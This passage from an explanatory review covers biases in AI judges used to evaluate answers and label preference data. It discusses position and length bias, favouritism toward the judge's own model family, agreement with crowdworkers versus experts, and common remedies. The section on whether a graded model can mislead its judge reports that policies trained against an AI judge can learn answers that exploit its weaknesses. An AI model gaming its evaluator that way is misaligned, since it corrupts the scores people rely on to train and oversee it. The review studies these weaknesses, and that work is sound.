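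Newer judges depend less on the order of the answers, at least when one answer is clearly better. In Lukassen and colleagues' tests, swapping the answers changed at most 6 more verdicts in 100 than repeating the comparison without a swap, compared with 37 and 21 more for two judges from 2024. Not every recent model has improved this much. According to *BayesJudge* (2026), when Claude Haiku 4.5 chose by position, it chose the second response 794 times and the first only once, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash had almost no preference for either position.

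Close pairs remain difficult for AI judges. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) compared summaries of similar length and found that 24% to 53% of verdicts reversed when the summaries swapped places. The favoured position was usually the one next to the source article. DeepSeek-V3.1 picked the first summary in both orders on 52% of pairs when the article came first, but picked the second in both orders on 26% when the article came last. A developer therefore cannot measure a judge's position bias under one layout and use that figure to correct its verdicts under another. Preference training often compares two answers from the same model, so it may produce many close pairs.

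### When judges agree with each other

Different AI judges can agree closely. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) had four AI judges label 2,400 answers to questions about criminal law. They used a fixed rule to turn one judge's labels into 1,220 preference pairs. When they rebuilt the pairs from the other judges' labels, 91.7% kept the same winner and 1.2% reversed.

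However, most of those pairs were easy to judge. In 957 of them, the deciding difference was whether the model had answered or declined, and the judges agreed on that 99.9% of the time. They agreed much less on whether the documents supported an answer, with a kappa of 0.38. No legal experts checked the labels.

Zarei and colleagues found kappas of 0.29 to 0.52 between pairs of AI judges on the harder question of which summary was better overall. Two researchers who compared chatbot answers in a study by Awuni and colleagues had a kappa of 0.48. The tasks differ, but these figures don't indicate that AI judges agree with one another more than people do.

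### Length, tone and citations

When Zarei and colleagues let four models write summaries without enforcing a length limit, AI judges chose the longer one in 74% of the pairs where they picked a winner. The winners were only 13 or 14 words longer on average. The researchers then used a word counter to send drafts back until they were close to a target length, and the longer summary's share of wins fell to 57%. Some of the original preference may have been reasonable, because a longer summary can include more facts, but the study had no human labels to test this.

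Padding is a cleaner test of length bias because it adds words without adding substance. GPT-3.5 Turbo favored padded answers, but the five 2026 judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested were all biased against them, and often stopped choosing the better answer once it was padded, even though the prompt told them to ignore length. Newer reward models also sometimes give lower scores to correct but wordy answers. Still, padding can make an answer less clear, so some of these changed verdicts may have been justified.

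The 2026 judges also changed verdicts when a rewrite gave an answer an emotional tone, such as anger or cheerfulness, and when the better answer gained an invented citation. A person might trust an answer more because of its citations, but these judges tended to become less likely to choose it. Penalizing an invented source may be reasonable, and the researchers did not test real ones. They also did not test confident wording on its own. The closest evidence is that the reward models described earlier scored correct answers lower when the answers began with an expression of doubt.

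Few of these tests directly compare people and AI judges. Lukassen and colleagues cite one earlier study in which AI judges favoured longer answers more than people did, and another in which fake references and rich formatting swayed both. The first study is consistent with AI labels being more biased, but the second shows that human labels have some of the same biases.

### Preference for a judge's own family

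A judge can seem to favour models from its own family simply because they write better answers. To avoid this mistake, Awuni and colleagues kept the answers fixed and changed the judge:

own-family lift = support from the same-family judge − average support from the other judges

Qwen's answers received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other judges, a difference of 7.6 points. Yi's answers were weaker, with 49.7% support from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the others, but the difference was the same. It was 3.4 points for Llama and 8.4 for Gemma. Comparing each judge's support for its own family with its support for other families would have put Qwen's bias at 16 points and Yi's at about zero.

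Not all AI judges favor models from their own family. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a similar comparison and found that Gemma and Llama judges slightly favored their own families, but a Qwen judge was slightly harsher on its own family than other judges were.

Familiar wording may explain part of judges' preference for answers from their own model family. Each token of a same-family answer was about twice as predictable to the judge as a token from another family. Accounting for predictability reduced the own-family effect by 61% in Awuni and colleagues' statistical model, though this does not prove that predictability caused the effect. When *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared only highly predictable answers, judges still favoured their own outputs on a coding test, but the preference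 nearly disappeared on a medical test.

An AI judge that picks its own wrong answer may also seem to prefer its own work when it just can't tell which answer is right. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. On a reading test, Llama 4 Scout backed its own wrong answers 35.3% of the time, only 6.5 points more than it backed other models' wrong answers. About half of the earlier findings they re-examined lost statistical significance.

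An AI judge's preference for responses from its own model family can distort a ranking of different companies' models. This matters less when both responses come from the model being trained, because they belong to the same family. A judge that gives higher scores to predictable text could still push that model towards the judge's own style, but Awuni and colleagues did not train a model to test this.

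### Crowdworkers, experts and voters

Jha also checked whose labels the three judges matched. All three agreed more with MultiPref's crowdworkers than with its experts:

| Judge | Verdicts reversed by swapping | Agreement with crowdworkers | Agreement with experts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 44.6% | 53.8% | 46.9% | 6.9 points |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 24.5% | 47.9% | 42.7% | 5.2 points |
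| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 23.7% | 46.9% | 43.2% | 3.7 points |

The agreement figures leave out pairs on which a judge contradicted itself. In Jha's planned main analysis, which included them, the differences shrank to 2.6, 4.3 and 2.2 points, and two of the three could plausibly be zero. Jha first blamed noisy labels, but if that were right, the most consistent judge should have leaned most towards the crowdworkers, and it leaned least. The lean means that a claim such as "our judge agrees with humans 80% of the time" depends partly on which humans the developer hired. It doesn't prove that the judges were wrong, since the two experts disagreed with each other on half the pairs.

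AI judges match online votes even less well. In *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) collected 1.17 million answers from Zhihu, Quora and Reddit and ranked answers to the same question by votes. They tested four AI judges, and the average correlation between a judge's ranking and the votes ranged from −0.13 to 0.18, where 0 means no relationship. When the researchers asked models to write answers for higher engagement, the models added explicit reasoning, but real engagement was more closely associated with emotion and memorable phrasing.

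These results do not show that the AI judges are wrong about what people prefer. When 100 people compared AI answers with real ones from the same platforms, they preferred the AI answers 60.4% of the time. Online votes also depend on who sees an answer and when. The judges may therefore be closer to paid raters than to online voters.

### Could judges inherit human biases?

Most AI judges are language models whose own training included human preferences, so a bias could pass from raters to a judge and on to the next model. The evidence for each step varies:

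1. Raters' labels contain shared biases. Several studies show this for length, assertiveness and agreement with the user.
2. Reward models learn those biases. The reward model used for Claude 2 often favoured agreement with hard-to-spot misconceptions, but in other cases the source of a reward model's faults is unclear.
3. Training against a biased reward makes a policy produce more of the favoured trait. Both theory and experiments support this.
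4. The trained policy, when used as a judge, rewards the same trait in other models' answers. This is still a conjecture.
5. A model trained on a biased judge's labels picks up the bias. Meta showed this with judges that it had instructed to reward values such as social harmony.

Crowdworkers supply much of the preference data for open models, and Jha suggests that the fourth step could explain why judges agree with them more than with experts. But Jha had no records of how the three judges were trained. Researchers could test the explanation directly by training one copy of a model on crowdworkers' labels and another on experts' labels, then comparing the two as judges.

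Human labels are unlikely to explain every bias, since it is hard to see how the same kind of rater could teach Qwen to favour Qwen and Yi to favour Yi. A bias can also appear when a developer turns a language model into a different kind of judge. Lukassen and colleagues tested typed decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. When the prompt claimed that most people preferred the worse answer, the ordinary language model Qwen3.8-27B changed 6 verdicts in 100 beyond chance, while two decision models built on it changed 26 and 27. The experiment could not show whether the extra training, the form of the request or the lack of a written explanation caused the difference.

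### Can the graded model mislead its judge?

Training against an AI judge can produce answers that fool it, as Zhou's maths experiment and Meta's early runs with rubrics showed. AI judges also respond to how a case is presented. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), AI advocates argued legal cases before AI judges. Reversing the order of the two sides changed some verdicts, even after the researchers allowed for ordinary inconsistency and for judges that favoured one position. The researchers did not train the advocates to exploit this.

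When training uses an AI judge's scores directly as the reward, the same judge scores every answer. If the judge has a weakness, the policy can try thousands of answers until some exploit it. A reward model trained on human labels has the same problem, but individual human raters see far fewer answers and do not all have the same weaknesses.

### What the usual remedies achieve

Defenders of AI judges reply that developers can correct many of these faults cheaply. For example, they can ask for a verdict on each pair in both orders and average the results, which cancels any constant preference for one position. Lukassen and colleagues found that doing this with the typed decision models doubled the cost and changed accuracy by −0.2 to +3.8 points. The method also loses information. Awuni and colleagues counted a pair as a tie when the verdict reversed with the order, which left more than half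 of their pairs without a winner.

Letting an AI judge call a tie and having it write an analysis before its verdict can make it more consistent. Zarei and colleagues asked judges to rate four qualities separately, with the answers shown in both orders. Together, the two changes cut disagreement between the orders by 44% to 65%. In one setting, GPT-4o-mini's disagreement fell from 82.2% to 36.4%. But much of the improvement came from ties. Judges called a tie in both orders on 51% to 67% of comparisons and picked the same winner in both on only 9% to 29%. Neither change reliably reduced disagreement on its own, and the study did not test whether the new verdicts were closer to people's.

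Reasoning before a verdict does little to stop AI judges favouring their own outputs, according to Roytburg and colleagues. Hiding the author's name removed only about 8% of the bias in a medical test described in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026). Detailed rubrics can bring AI judges closer to experts, but judges using them still favour their own outputs.

Stronger AI judges are less biased by the order of the answers. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compared eight judges and found that the more accurate ones changed fewer verdicts when the answers swapped places. Even so, MiniMax-M2.7, one of the stronger judges, changed 14.7% of its verdicts.

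Panels of AI judges help only if their members make different mistakes. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the jury formula in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* gives 81.6%, barely better than one judge. In that study's tests, majority voting didn't improve reliability because the judges' errors were too closely related.

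Choosing judges from several model families can balance out each judge's bias toward models from its own family. Awuni and colleagues found that changing the mix of families altered 18.5% of outcomes relative to a balanced panel. Balance does not help when an answer misleads judges from every family. Lukassen and colleagues found that the same prompts tended to cause errors in both typed decision models and ordinary AI judges, so a panel that combined the two would often make the same mistake.
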